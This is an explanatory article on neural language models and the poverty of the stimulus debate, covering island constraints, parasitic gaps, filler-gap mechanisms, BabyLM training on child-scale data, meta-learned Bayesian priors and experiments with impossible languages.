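A network might show a weaker effect inside an island just because it loses information about earlier words whenever a sentence becomes complicated, and not because it has learned about islands. Wilcox and colleagues checked this with pronouns, which can be linked to a noun across an island's boundary. After "The actress said whether they insulted", a network should still give "her" a higher probability than "his". The networks' preference for the matching pronoun was as strong inside islands as outside them.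 This rules out simple forgetting for six of the island types, but the researchers could not construct the control for the seventh, which involves modifiers such as "how expensive".

An earlier study, *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019), tested whether a filler still affects a network's predictions after an island ends. For Google's network, leaving out the filler raised surprisal by only about 1 bit at a gap inside an island, but by 2 to 5 bits at a permitted gap after it. The network had kept the filler in its internal state through the island, even though the filler had little effect on its predictions there.

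Chowdhury and Zamparelli found in 2018 that networks gave low probabilities to sentences with island violations, but also to complicated yes/no questions, which have no wh-movement and so cannot violate an island. They concluded that the networks were responding to complexity and word order. Wilcox and colleagues reply that the probability of a whole sentence depends on many factors, and that a network could handle islands correctly but not yes/no questions. Their measure is better suited to isolating the effect of the filler, and their ordinary sentences with "that" are about as complex as the matching islands with "whether".

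The results depend on the choice of test sentences. In *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018), the first version of this work, Gulordava's network failed on clauses with "whether", Google's failed on relative clauses with "that", and both failed on subjects. The later study used a larger set of sentences and found island effects in all these cases except for subjects in Gulordava's network. Its tests also average over many sentences, so a significant reduction does not mean that the network treats every island, or any island, as completely closed.

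Wilcox and colleagues nonetheless call their results a "strong refutation" of the poverty of the stimulus argument as it applies to islands. They argue that because their networks had no built-in grammar, a learner does not need innate knowledge of islands to acquire them.

### Parasitic gaps and movement out of both halves

A learner could roughly learn what islands are and still miss the cases where English allows a gap inside one. *Simplicity-Based Language Modeling Using Artificial Neural Networks* (Lan, 2024) reports a study by Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir that tested two such cases.

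One example is the parasitic gap, which is acceptable only when the sentence has another gap. In "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", the filler "who" is the object of both "talking to" and "annoy". Adding "you" after "annoy" removes the second gap, so "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is unacceptable.

The other is across-the-board movement. If one of two phrases joined by "and" contains a gap, the other must contain one too. "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is grammatical, but adding "you" after "annoy" makes it ungrammatical.

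The three researchers generated 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement. They tested seven models, trained on between 8.6 million and about 400 billion tokens. They first measured whether each model gave a lower probability to the bad continuation, "you", than to the good one, "soon". GPT-3 did best, with 40.9% correct on parasitic gaps and 71.6% on across-the-board movement. No other model exceeded 18.1% on parasitic gaps or 30.1% on across-the-board movement.

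These scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that something other than grammar was pushing the models towards "you". To account for this possibility, Lan and colleagues used a second measure, a difference in differences. A model passes if a filler makes the gap more probable relative to "you", even if "you" is still the more probable of the two. Scores generally rose, but only GPT-3 and another very large model, GPT-J, did convincingly well. A transformer trained on Wikipedia reached 56.7% on across-the-board movement and only 14.4% on parasitic gaps.

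To test whether this transformer could learn the constructions at all, the researchers added 200 simplified examples to its training text. Its difference-in-differences score rose to 97.2% on across-the-board movement and 65.5% on parasitic gaps. The researchers tentatively conclude that the original text contained too little evidence, and that people, who hear far less language than the largest models are trained on, must have some relevant innate knowledge. The conclusion rests on a single training run, and even after the extra examples the model preferred "soon" to "you" in only 5.3% of the sentences with parasitic gaps.

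*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) tested eight models on both constructions and again reported failure.

### The dispute over the test sentences

Two replies from the University of Auckland attribute part of the failure to the test. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, point out that the first measure compares different words. In one set of sentences, GPT-2's surprisal was 4.14 bits for "you" and 22.98 bits for "soon". Across all the sentences, the word that signals a gap was on average about 11.5 bits more surprising than the word it was compared with, whether or not there was a filler. Many words could follow a gap, so any particular one is likely to have a low probability even when the model predicts a gap.

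That explains the very low scores on the first measure, but GPT-2 also fails the second measure on the same set. Replacing "that" with "who" lowered the surprisal of "soon" by 0.36 bits, as it should have, but it also lowered the surprisal of "you" by 1.63 bits, when it should have raised it.

The other reply, *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock, 2025), finds fault with the sentences themselves. "John's talking to" can mean either "John is talking to" or the talking that John does. The ambiguity matters because "I know what John's doing is going to annoy you" is grammatical, with "what John's doing" as the subject of "is going to annoy you". A model that parses "who John's talking to" in the same way has some reason to predict "you".

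The Auckland group removed the ambiguous sentences, then wrote new ones with simpler subjects. One of the new sentences is "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon". The table shows GPT-2's results in the two papers.

| Test sentences | Gap preferred outright | Gap preferred more strongly with a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Original 8,064 sets | 5.6% | 68.8% |
| 5,760 sets without the ambiguity | 7.0% | 72.9% |
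| 10 new sets | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| 33 new sets | 51.5% | 87.9% |

Removing the ambiguity barely changed the scores, so the ambiguity alone explains little. The new sentences made a much larger difference, but they also changed the vocabulary and the structure of the subject, so it is unclear which change helped. Forty-three sets is also a small sample compared with 8,064.

The group also used the 33 new sets to run a test like that of Wilcox and colleagues. The test used sentences such as "The investigators know who the story about is likely to damage", with every combination of gaps after "about" and "damage". The table shows how much replacing "that" with "who" changed GPT-2's surprisal at the second position.

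| Gap after "about" | Gap after "damage" | Effect of "who" |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | −2.61 bits |
| no | yes | −3.50 bits |
| yes | no | +1.32 bits |
| no | no | +4.22 bits |

All four effects go in the expected direction. With a filler, GPT-2 gave a higher probability to a gap after "damage" and a lower probability to a noun phrase there. Pistotti and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has robust knowledge of the principles behind parasitic gaps.

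The numbers support a weaker conclusion. "Who" still has an effect later in the sentence, so GPT-2 does not treat the gap after "about" as the only one that "who" needs. But that gap reduces the effect of "who" on a noun phrase after "damage" from 4.22 bits to 1.32. English still requires a second gap there, so the effect should stay large. GPT-2 seems to treat the first gap as partly satisfying "who". A model that overlooked the first gap altogether would also pass all four tests, so they do not show that GPT-2 has learned what makes a parasitic gap acceptable.

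### The rule behind parasitic gaps

Everaert and his co-authors had a more specific rule in mind, that an ordinary gap cannot c-command a parasitic gap. They compare "Guess which politician your interest in clearly appeals to" with "Guess which politician clearly loves your interest in". Both have two gaps, but the second sentence is bad because its ordinary gap, the subject of "loves", c-commands the parasitic gap after "in". In the good sentence, neither gap c-commands the other.

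A rule based on word order cannot replace this one, because the parasitic gap in a good sentence can come first, as in the sentence about "your interest", or last, as in "Who did you talk to without recognizing?" A proper test would include both orders and the bad sentence with "loves". The Auckland sentences and Lan's all have the parasitic gap first.

*Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested both orders by collecting models' judgements of sentences. GPT-4's judgements matched the expected ones almost perfectly in English and well in Norwegian. The models generally judged a parasitic gap unacceptable without the other gap it needs, whichever came first. This is the best evidence that a network can learn much of the pattern. But GPT-4 learned from far more text than any person encounters, possibly including linguists' discussions of parasitic gaps.

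The 2015 article said that statistical tools would not *elucidate* the properties of parasitic gaps. A network that correctly judges sentences with these gaps does not explain why English has the pattern, so its success does not refute that claim. If the article is read more broadly, as a forecast that no system trained on text would learn to handle parasitic gaps, the evidence does not favour it.

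### Islands and "wanna" in newer tests

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested three kinds of island with 500 sentence pairs each. One pair is "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" and "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" GPT-2 gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 95.1% of the pairs. GPT-5.4 got more than 90% right in every category of the benchmark. A 5-gram model trained on 100 million words scored 63.9% on islands, so nearby words are of limited help. Transformers and LSTMs trained on the same amount of text scored about 82%.

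The benchmark also covers "wanna", where GPT-2 got only 43.6% right, worse than guessing. A transformer of the same design got 92.1% after training on 100 million words, a large share of them transcribed speech. Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had rarely seen the word, because people seldom write it. GPT-2's failure is therefore better evidence about its training text than about what a transformer can learn.

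The high score also needs careful interpretation. A typical pair contrasts the grammatical "When do you wanna laugh?" with the ungrammatical "Who do you wanna laugh?" A model could reject the second question just because "laugh" does not usually take an object, without detecting a silent copy of "who" between "want" and "to". The 5-gram model got 73.6% right, which suggests that such shortcuts help. "Who do you want to laugh?" would be a useful control because it has the same verb and filler but is grammatical.

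### One mechanism or several

Fillers and gaps also occur outside questions. "The boy who the man liked", "It was the boy that the man liked" and "The boy, the man liked" all have a gap after "liked". Generative linguists explain these constructions with the same basic operation. A network could instead learn each one separately and still pass every behavioural test.

In *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, Howitt and colleagues (2024) trained LSTMs on examples of particular constructions and tested them on others. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) write in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* that the results suggested little generalisation. They looked inside larger networks instead.

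Boguraev and his co-authors started with pairs such as "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked". After the first, a full stop should follow. After the second, the network should expect an object such as "him". They then looked for a direction in the network's internal vectors that carries this difference, and used it to alter the vector for the second sentence:

new **b** = **b** + (**s** · **a** − **b** · **a**) **a**

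Here **b** is the vector for the sentence without a filler, **s** is the vector for the sentence with one, and **a** is the direction, a vector of length 1. The dot product **s** · **a** measures how far **s** extends in that direction. In an invented example, **b** is (2, 5), **s** is (7, 1) and **a** is (1, 0). The new vector is then (7, 5), with its first number from **s** and its second from **b**. If the network now predicts a full stop after "I know that the man liked", the direction carries information about the filler that the network uses.

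The crucial step was to find the direction with some constructions and apply it to others. If a direction found with questions also makes the network predict a gap after "It was clear that the man liked", the network must process questions and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked" partly by the same mechanism. The researchers tried this with seven constructions, using models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, an openly available family of transformers.

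The directions carried over to constructions that the researchers had left out when finding them, but had much less effect on two control tasks, one of which was subject-verb agreement. The network had therefore learned something general about fillers and gaps, not just a separate pattern for each construction. This does not directly contradict the earlier study, which tested whether small LSTMs could extend what they had learned from one construction to another. Pythia had been trained on ordinary text that contained all seven constructions.

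The results did not match linguistic theory perfectly. Transfer was stronger when both fillers referred to people or both to things, although this makes no difference to the structure. It also varied between constructions, which *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) summarises as transfer from frequent constructions, such as questions, to rare ones, such as "The boy, the man liked". Boguraev and colleagues found that the mechanism did not seem to carry over between one-clause and two-clause sentences. In a standard generative account, an extra clause should not require a different mechanism.

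*Causal Drawbridges* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to islands, which it treats as places where a general filler-gap mechanism is blocked. The blocking is a matter of degree. English speakers readily accept "What did she go to the shop and buy?", even though the gap is in only one of the two phrases joined by "and". Whether such a gap is acceptable depends partly on what the two phrases mean, so a model whose response varied with meaning would be more like a speaker than one that rejected every such gap.

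### Norwegian and Dutch

Nearly all this evidence concerns English. Norwegian is a useful comparison because its constraints on fillers and gaps are very different, so a network that applied the English pattern to it would be wrong. Boguraev and his co-authors describe the results of a 2023 study of Norwegian by Kobzeva and colleagues as mixed. GPT-4's good judgements of Norwegian parasitic gaps are more encouraging, but GPT-4 is a much larger model and parasitic gaps are a different construction.

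Dutch offers another possible test. Everaert and his co-authors discuss the sentence "Ik ben er speciaal voor naar toe vertrokken", roughly "I went there especially for it". One short word, "er", supplies both "there" and "it", so it belongs in two places. They suggest that this long-standing puzzle may be a special case of the parasitic gap. If so, a network that had learned the general pattern in Dutch should handle "er" the same way as longer fillers.

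Similar islands appear in many unrelated languages, and a network's success in learning the islands of English from English text does not explain why. Wilcox and colleagues accept this, and expect the strongest arguments for or against innate grammar to come from similarities and differences between languages, no longer from whether a learner could acquire the islands of any one language.

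## Whether networks can learn from as much language as a child hears

Most of the networks that have learned grammar well were trained on far more language than any child hears. Their success refutes the claim that a network cannot learn grammar at all, but leaves open whether one could learn it from a child's experience.

The sceptics sometimes treated these claims as one. Everaert and colleagues moved from how children acquire language to what statistical tools could do with huge collections of text, where scarce evidence is much less of a problem. Chater and Manning were more careful, asking whether a child's input is too poor for learning any large grammar or whether only certain patterns are unlearnable.

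### How many words a child hears

Estimates of how much language children hear vary widely, as the figures Yang and colleagues collected for five-year-olds show. *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) gives the figure for age three, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) gives the one for age 13.

| Learner | Amount of language |
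|---|---|
| American child by age 3 | 10 to 33 million words |
| Child by age 5, three estimates | 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, 6 to 60 million words |
| Child by age 13 | under 100 million words |
| Gulordava's LSTM, 2018 | 90 million tokens |
| GPT-2, 2019 | about 8 billion tokens |
| GPT-3, 2020 | about 114 billion words |
| Later large models | trillions of words |

A child who hears ten million words a year would need about 800 years to hear as many words as GPT-2 was trained on, and 100,000 years to hear a trillion. Gulordava's network was trained on no more words than a teenager has heard, but they came from Wikipedia, where sentences average 25 words, compared with five in recorded speech to American children.

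Children near the bottom of the range also learn their language, so 10 million words is a stricter test of a network than 50 million.

### What an ideal learner could infer

E. Mark Gold proved that, under certain assumptions, a learner cannot settle on the right language however many sentences it hears. Chater and Manning contrast this with more hopeful results. James Horning proved that a learner can very probably acquire a close approximation of a phrase-structure grammar if the sentences are independent random samples of the language. Chater and Paul Vitányi extended the result to any language that a computable process can generate. Both results apply to an ideal learner that finds the shortest possible description of what it has heard, which no real learner can be expected to do.

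Chater and Manning's formula, in which *n* obedient sentences favour a rule by 1/*p*ⁿ, gives a more concrete answer. Suppose that *p*, the probability that a sentence obeys the rule by chance, is 0.99 and that stating the rule takes 20 yes-or-no choices, each of which halves its prior probability. The odds against the rule are then 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. The evidence outweighs them when

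(1/0.99)ⁿ > 2²⁰, or *n* > 20 × ln 2 / (−ln 0.99) ≈ 1,379.4

So 1,380 sentences are enough. If each has five words, a child who hears ten million words a year hears that many sentences in about a quarter of a day. Learning a rule that takes 40 choices to state requires only twice as many sentences, but rarer evidence raises the number much more.

| Sentences that would break the rule if it did not exist | Sentences needed | Words, at five per sentence |
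|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 132 | 660 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,380 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 138,600 | about 693,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 13.9 million | about 69 million |

By this estimate, a child could take less than a month to learn a rule that matters in one sentence out of 10,000. A rule would be too rare to learn by the age of five only if it mattered in close to one sentence in a million or fewer.

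But the calculation assumes a lot about the learner. The learner has already thought of the rule and only has to decide whether to adopt it, whereas a child must first find it among countless alternatives. The learner also knows how often to expect violations, and treats their absence as evidence for the rule. The calculation assumes that the learner never hears a slip of the tongue, because a single violation would permanently rule out a strict rule. The learner also counts each sentence as new evidence, although parents often repeat themselves.

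The formula therefore shows that the words a child hears may contain enough information. Experiments are needed to find out whether a neural network can extract it.

### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is an annual competition, first held in 2023, to train the best language model on limited text. One track allows 10 million words and another 100 million. The usual measure of grammar is BLiMP, the set of minimal pairs on which guessing scores 50%. The table combines figures from Mueller and colleagues with figures from several rounds collected in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026).

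| BLiMP score | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 winner, ELC-BERT | 80% | 85% |
| 2024 winner, GPT-BERT | 81.2% | 86.1% |
| Leading entries of 2025 | 71% | 77% |

Individual people agree with the expected answers 88.6% of the time, so GPT-BERT came within 2.5 points of the human score. The gap is wider when GPT-BERT is compared with the pooled judgement of all the participants, which is right 96% of the time. Neither comparison is exact, because the organisers removed test sentences with words that were rare in or missing from the training text, while people judged examples from the full set.

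GPT-BERT learns both by predicting the next word, as GPT does, and by filling in hidden words, as BERT does. Its designers chose the training text themselves, and only about 10% of it was speech to children. The network therefore learned from about as much language as a child hears, but not from the same kind of language.

The network also read its text many times. The first two rounds set no limit on repetition, and Mueller and colleagues found that entries that used more computing power tended to score higher. The organisers argued that people, too, can go back to language they remember. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers did not justify this, and that a child hears each sentence only once. The objection has force, since a child may remember some sentences but a network rereads all of them word for word. In 2025 the organisers limited training to ten passes, which may partly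 explain the lower scores, though entrants were competing on other tests as well.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced another track for the latest round, covering English, Dutch and Chinese. On 8 September 2026, one model led the public leaderboard for models trained on 10 million words of English with an overall score of 42.25. According to Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, an automated research system built at Zhejiang University, Qiushi Engine, had developed it. The overall score averages nine measures, including how well the model predicts human reading times, so it is not a percentage of correct answers. On BLiMP, this model and nine other leading entries scored between 67% and 73%.

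Networks in the competition learned a good deal of grammar from a hundred million words, but very little about the world. In 2024 the best score on a test of basic world knowledge was 58.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

### Training on speech to children

BLiMP mostly tests common constructions rather than the rare ones at issue in the poverty of the stimulus argument. Yedetore and colleagues studied the argument's classic example, the rule that forms a question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb. They trained LSTMs and transformers on 8.5 million words that adults had spoken to North American children. Both types predicted words better than a 5-gram model, and most of the networks did well on a test of other grammatical rules.

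The researchers then took statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try" and gave the networks six possible questions for each. The correct one is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" The networks most often chose the equivalent of "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which puts the first auxiliary at the front. Two of the six questions can be formed without reference to word order: the correct one, and "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?", which repeats the main auxiliary. The LSTMs chose one of these two 26% of the time and the transformers 27%, while choosing at random would have given 33%.

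In a second experiment, the networks learned to turn statements into questions from 10,870 pairs taken from real conversations. On new pairs like these, they almost always began the question with the right word. When the word-order rule and the correct rule gave different answers, they followed the word-order rule more often. For some pairs of auxiliaries, they usually put the same one at the front, wherever it stood in the statement. Training them first to predict every word did not reliably help, although it had helped the networks that Ahuja and colleagues trained on artificial sentences.

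Yang and colleagues have since tested networks trained on up to 100 million words of speech and simple writing. Their benchmark also covers reflexive pronouns. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the pronoun must refer to the girl, so "himself" would be wrong. The table shows the transformers' scores beside results from earlier studies of children.

| | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words | Younger children | Older children |
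|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.0% | 54.1% | 51.9% | 38% (about 3 to 4½) | 80% (about 4½ to 6) |
| Reflexives | 53.4% | 62.1% | 73.1% | 57.5% (4 to 4½) | 89.4% (6 to 6½) |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the networks chose between two sentences while the children had to produce sentences or act them out. The younger children's 38% also understates what they know, since children's mistakes usually have the right auxiliary at the front, as in "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?" But the trends clearly differ, as children master these questions before they start school, while the transformers stayed close to chance with ten times as much text.

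Training on far more text than a child hears helps. GPT-2 scored 78.7% on the questions, and GPT-5.4 scored above 90%. The failure is therefore in learning from only as much language as a child hears, and for this construction it has persisted so far.

This does not prove that children are born with a preference for phrases. Yang and colleagues also in effect gave transformers such a preference, by training them on 10 million words with parse trees to guide their attention. The transformers' grammar improved in general, and they gained some advantage on questions, but they still did not consistently match children. Bazin and colleagues similarly conclude, about this line of research as a whole, that language models' failures do not prove the poverty of the stimulus argument right. They also reject the claim, which they attribute to Futrell and Mahowald among others, that the models have refuted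 it.

### A network with a Bayesian learner's preferences

If ordinary networks need too many examples, researchers can try to give them a better starting point. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), McCoy and Griffiths took this starting point from a Bayesian program by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi. That program can work out the rule behind many artificial languages from ten or fewer strings, but it is too slow to learn from millions of words of English.

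McCoy and Griffiths transferred its preferences by meta-learning:

1. They defined a large family of artificial languages by combining a few operations, such as joining two symbols, choosing between them or repeating them. "One or more copies of AB" gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, much as English can add one prepositional phrase after another in "under the vase on the table in the library". Languages that need fewer operations are more probable.
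2. They drew a language at random and generated two sets of strings from it, one for training and one for testing.
3. They trained a temporary copy of an LSTM on the first set and measured its errors on the second.
4. They adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn that language better, and then repeated the process with thousands of other languages.

They then tested the network on 56 languages that were not in its training data. It learned them from nearly as few examples as the Bayesian program did, while the same LSTM with ordinary random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The network was also faster, taking at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian program took between one minute and seven days.

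The benefits for English were much smaller. McCoy and Griffiths used the same 8.5 million words of speech to children and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Meta-learning lowered it only from 19.75 to 19.67. It helped more when data were scarce, lowering perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2 in a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text. Grammar improved most clearly in sentences with repeated phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", which have the kind of repetition built into the artificial languages.

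*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the network acquired a Bayesian prior. A prior penalises needlessly complicated hypotheses throughout learning, while good starting weights have no such continuing effect. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after at most 15 passes through the small sets of examples. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, the network increasingly memorised its examples and got worse at predicting new strings.

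They also tested it on strings of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. After training on 1,000 strings with no more than 16 *a*'s, the network ended strings in the right place when they had up to 38 *a*'s, but ended longer ones too early. The Bayesian program had found the exact rule, which works at any length. The original comparison didn't show this difference because it scored only the 25 most frequent strings, nearly all of them short.

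This undermines the claim that the network learns like a Bayesian program. But the network generalised to strings more than twice as long as any it had seen, and Well and colleagues do not challenge the results on English.

Both sides of the older debate can use the experiment. A nativist can say that the network learned quickly only because it began with suitable expectations about language, and that the same design was ten times slower without them. An opponent can reply that these expectations were just weights that a standard network had acquired from examples, and that joining and repeating things is not unique to grammar. McCoy and Griffiths treat meta-learning only as a tool for building a learner with known preferences, and make no claim about where human preferences come from. Other researchers could use the tool to compare rival proposals about children, but this first set of preferences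 made too little difference to English to favour either side.

### Sight, action and conversation

Text leaves out much of what children can use to learn language, including what Yedetore and colleagues list as the melody of speech, the visible surroundings, meaning and social interaction. A network might fail where a child succeeds because the transcripts lack a clue that the child had. The network's task is easier in one respect, because its text is already divided into words.

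Blind children learn language largely without difficulty, so sight cannot be essential to learning it. Pictures might still make learning faster, and the 2024 BabyLM challenge had a track for models trained on images and text together. Three teams entered eight models, and none beat the organisers' baselines. Combining images with text is hard for current methods, so this result is weak evidence about how much children gain from seeing.

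Meaning is a more promising candidate. A child who understands that "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" asks about trying, not seeing, has a strong hint about which verb "did" belongs to. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yedetore and Najoung Kim in which training with information about meaning improved how networks handled questions. They caution that most successes with this construction relied on artificial data.

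Children also use language to get things done, so they can ask for a biscuit and find out at once whether anyone understood. A network trained only on transcripts gets no such feedback. In *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025), Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues announced a track in which models could learn from a teacher that adapts its material to them.

How much conversation a child needs is uncertain. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that speech addressed to children matters a great deal for learning English and that overheard speech has a limited effect. But they also cite a study of the Tsimane, a foraging and farming people whose adults seldom speak directly to small children. If Tsimane children learn their language as reliably as other children do, then children don't need large amounts of speech addressed to them.

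These objections weaken the case for innate grammar as well as the case against it. A network trained on transcripts may fail because it lacks an inborn preference, or because it lacks the experiences a child has beyond hearing words.

### Children who go beyond their input

Some children end up with a more regular grammar than the people they learned from. In the late 1970s, deaf children in Nicaragua began to meet in large numbers at new schools. They had no common sign language, so they developed one. In 2004 Ann Senghas and two colleagues reported how signers described movements such as rolling downhill. Signers who had joined the community later, as young children, were more likely than the first signers to use separate signs for "roll" and "down", one after the other. Hearing Nicaraguans showed both at once when they gestured.

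Jenny Singleton and Elissa Newport described one deaf boy, known as Simon, who learned American Sign Language from parents who had learned it late and used parts of its grammar inconsistently. Simon used those parts more consistently than his parents did.

Training a network to predict words does not directly reward it for improving on its input in this way. Suppose the speakers in its training text use an ending correctly 70% of the time. The network's predictions are then best when it gives the ending a probability of 70%. But if it writes by always choosing the most probable form, it will use the ending every time. Simon's consistency could likewise have come from how he chose his signs rather than from what he had learned about their frequency.

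Networks also generalise to kinds of sentences they were not trained on. Yang and colleagues removed every sentence that directly shows the rule for "himself" and "herself" from some training sets. Transformers trained on 50 million words scored 65.1% on reflexives without those sentences in their training data and 62.1% with them.

The Nicaraguan children did something harder, because they had no finished grammar to discover. A comparable experiment would start with several networks that share no language but have a reason to communicate, and then have new networks learn from whatever the first ones produced.

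## Whether a network that learns a language explains anything about language

Even if a network learned every rule of English from ten million words of speech, linguists would still want to know why English has those rules and not others. Everaert and colleagues draw this distinction, which no test score can refute, at the end of *Structures, Not Strings*, where they write that "approximating observational phenomena is very different from formulating an explanatory account".

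Their article appeared in December 2015, a year before the first large study of subject-verb agreement in networks. Their appeal to explanation was therefore not a response to networks' success at prediction.

### What counts as an explanation

Their own explanation relies on an operation called Merge, which combines two items into a set. Merging "read" with "that book" gives {read, that book}. The members of a set have no order, so {that book, read} is the same set. If the mind works out meanings from such sets alone, it cannot have a rule like "the negative word comes third".

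Merge can also combine a structure with one of its own parts. Combining "John read which book" with "which book" gives {which book, John read which book}, which contains two copies of "which book" and underlies the question "Which book did John read?" The operation that builds phrases therefore also produces wh-movement, without an extra rule.

Two general facts about languages thus follow from one assumption, which also rules out many imaginable languages. A list of a network's weights provides no comparable explanation, even if the network accepts all the right sentences.

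The distinction between fitting data and explaining them is a standard for judging theories, so observations can't count against it, but they could count against Merge. They would do so if some language placed a word by counting, or if people learned counting rules as naturally as ordinary ones. Merge would also lose support if someone derived the same facts from weaker assumptions. Ahuja and his co-authors took a step in that direction when they found that networks trained to predict varied sentences tended to learn rules based on phrases. A linguist who dismissed every such rival because it wasn't a generative grammar would be using the demand for explanation to protect a theory.

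The evidence from people is limited. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 1993 study in which researchers taught an artificial language, with rules that linguists considered impossible, to four linguistics students and a man with an exceptional gift for languages who lived in a mental health facility. The man seems to have learned an odd word order and an odd agreement rule, but not a rule that placed a marker by counting words. The researchers did not report the results systematically.

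In a 2003 study, German speakers learned either real rules of Italian and Japanese or altered rules considered impossible in a human language, such as placing a negative marker after a fixed number of elements. They learned the altered Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition emphasise instead that the real and impossible rules engaged different areas of the brain. The learners may have solved the impossible rules as puzzles, without using their capacity for language. If so, ease of learning is a poor guide to which languages are possible, even in people.

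### The objection that networks can learn anything

Generative linguists want a theory of grammar to allow every language that people could acquire and no others. A learner with these limits, unlike one without them, would explain why languages resemble each other and how children find the right grammar from limited evidence.

Futrell and Mahowald compare this objection to a familiar complaint about Ptolemy's astronomy. Ptolemy described the planets' paths with circles moving on circles, and with enough circles he could have approximated any path. In a simpler case, a curve with five adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any five points on a graph. If it fits five observations of Mars perfectly, we learn nothing about Mars, because it would have fitted five invented observations just as well.

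Several of Chomsky's allies have applied this reasoning to language models. Andrea Moro and two colleagues wrote in 2023 that the distinction between possible and impossible languages "cannot be formulated by definition" for such models. Johan Bolhuis, Moro and two others wrote in 2024 that the models produce impossible languages at least as well as natural ones. In *Mission* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues collected these statements and found that the critics cited only one experimental study in support. That study, by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers (2020), showed that recurrent networks could learn agreement even in partly reversed sentences.

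Danny Fox and Roni Katzir object on different grounds. People sometimes say "the keys to the cabinet is", but linguists treat this as a slip by a speaker who knows the rule. Fox and Katzir argue that a network has no such knowledge behind its error-prone behaviour. Futrell and Mahowald answer that researchers can separate what a network's vectors contain from what its output uses, and that linguists, too, infer people's knowledge from their behaviour. The question-forming networks of 2018 illustrate the first point, since researchers could identify the main auxiliary from their vectors even though the networks did not use that information in their output. This separates knowledge from use, but does not yet show that a network can recognise its own slips.

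### Building impossible languages

Kallini and her co-authors tested the claim that networks learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. They altered every sentence in the English text from the BabyLM competition according to a rule. The table shows how most of their rules change an example sentence, "She reads her very old books today".

| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | a new random order for every sentence | old today her she books reads very |
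| Fixed shuffle | one scrambled order for each sentence length | old she today her books reads very |
| Local shuffle | one scrambled order within each group of three words | her she reads books very old today |
| Odd-even | the first, third, fifth and seventh words, then the rest | she her old today reads very books |
| Partial reversal | reverse everything after a randomly placed marker, R | she reads R today books old very her |
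| Full reversal | reverse the whole sentence, including the marker | today books old very her R reads she |
| Counting | replace the verb's ending with a marker, S, four words later | she read her very old books S today |

Most rules applied to tokens, which can be parts of words, and one version of the counting rule counted tokens instead of words. Each group of languages had its own control. For the counting rules, the control was English with the marker directly after the verb, as in "she read S her very old books today". The researchers trained five copies of the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on each language and measured their perplexity on new sentences at many points during training.

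A perfect learner would know the exact probability of every English sentence. If a reversible rule turns each sentence into a different string, each string has the same probability as the sentence it came from. The perfect learner would therefore have the same perplexity on English and on the altered language, so any difference in a real network's perplexity comes from the network.

No learner can undo the random shuffle. Seven different words have 5,040 possible orders. If English allowed only one of them, a perfect learner would need an extra log₂ 5,040, or about 12.3 bits, for each shuffled sentence, and its perplexity would be about 3.4 times as high. The random shuffle is harder for every learner, so its difficulty for networks is not evidence about their biases.

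GPT-2 did worst on the random shuffle, but it also did worse on the fixed shuffles than on English, even though a perfect learner could handle their rules. The local shuffles were the next hardest, and they were easier when the groups of words were smaller. Perplexity on the reversed languages was much closer to their control's, and the counting languages differed only minimally from theirs.

Kallini and colleagues then tested the counting rules more closely by measuring the surprisal of the marker where it belonged, and how much more surprising the next word was if the marker was missing. On both measures GPT-2 learned the control best, but it also learned to predict the marker four words after the verb. They next took a network's internal vectors for a sentence with a plural subject and inserted them while it processed the same sentence with a singular subject, which could switch the predicted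 marker from singular to plural. The networks carried the subject's number to the marker in the same way in all three languages, though the control network reached nearly perfect accuracy earlier in training.

These results refute the claim that such a network cannot prefer real languages to impossible ones. They also show that GPT-2 can learn a rule that Everaert and his co-authors say no human language could have.

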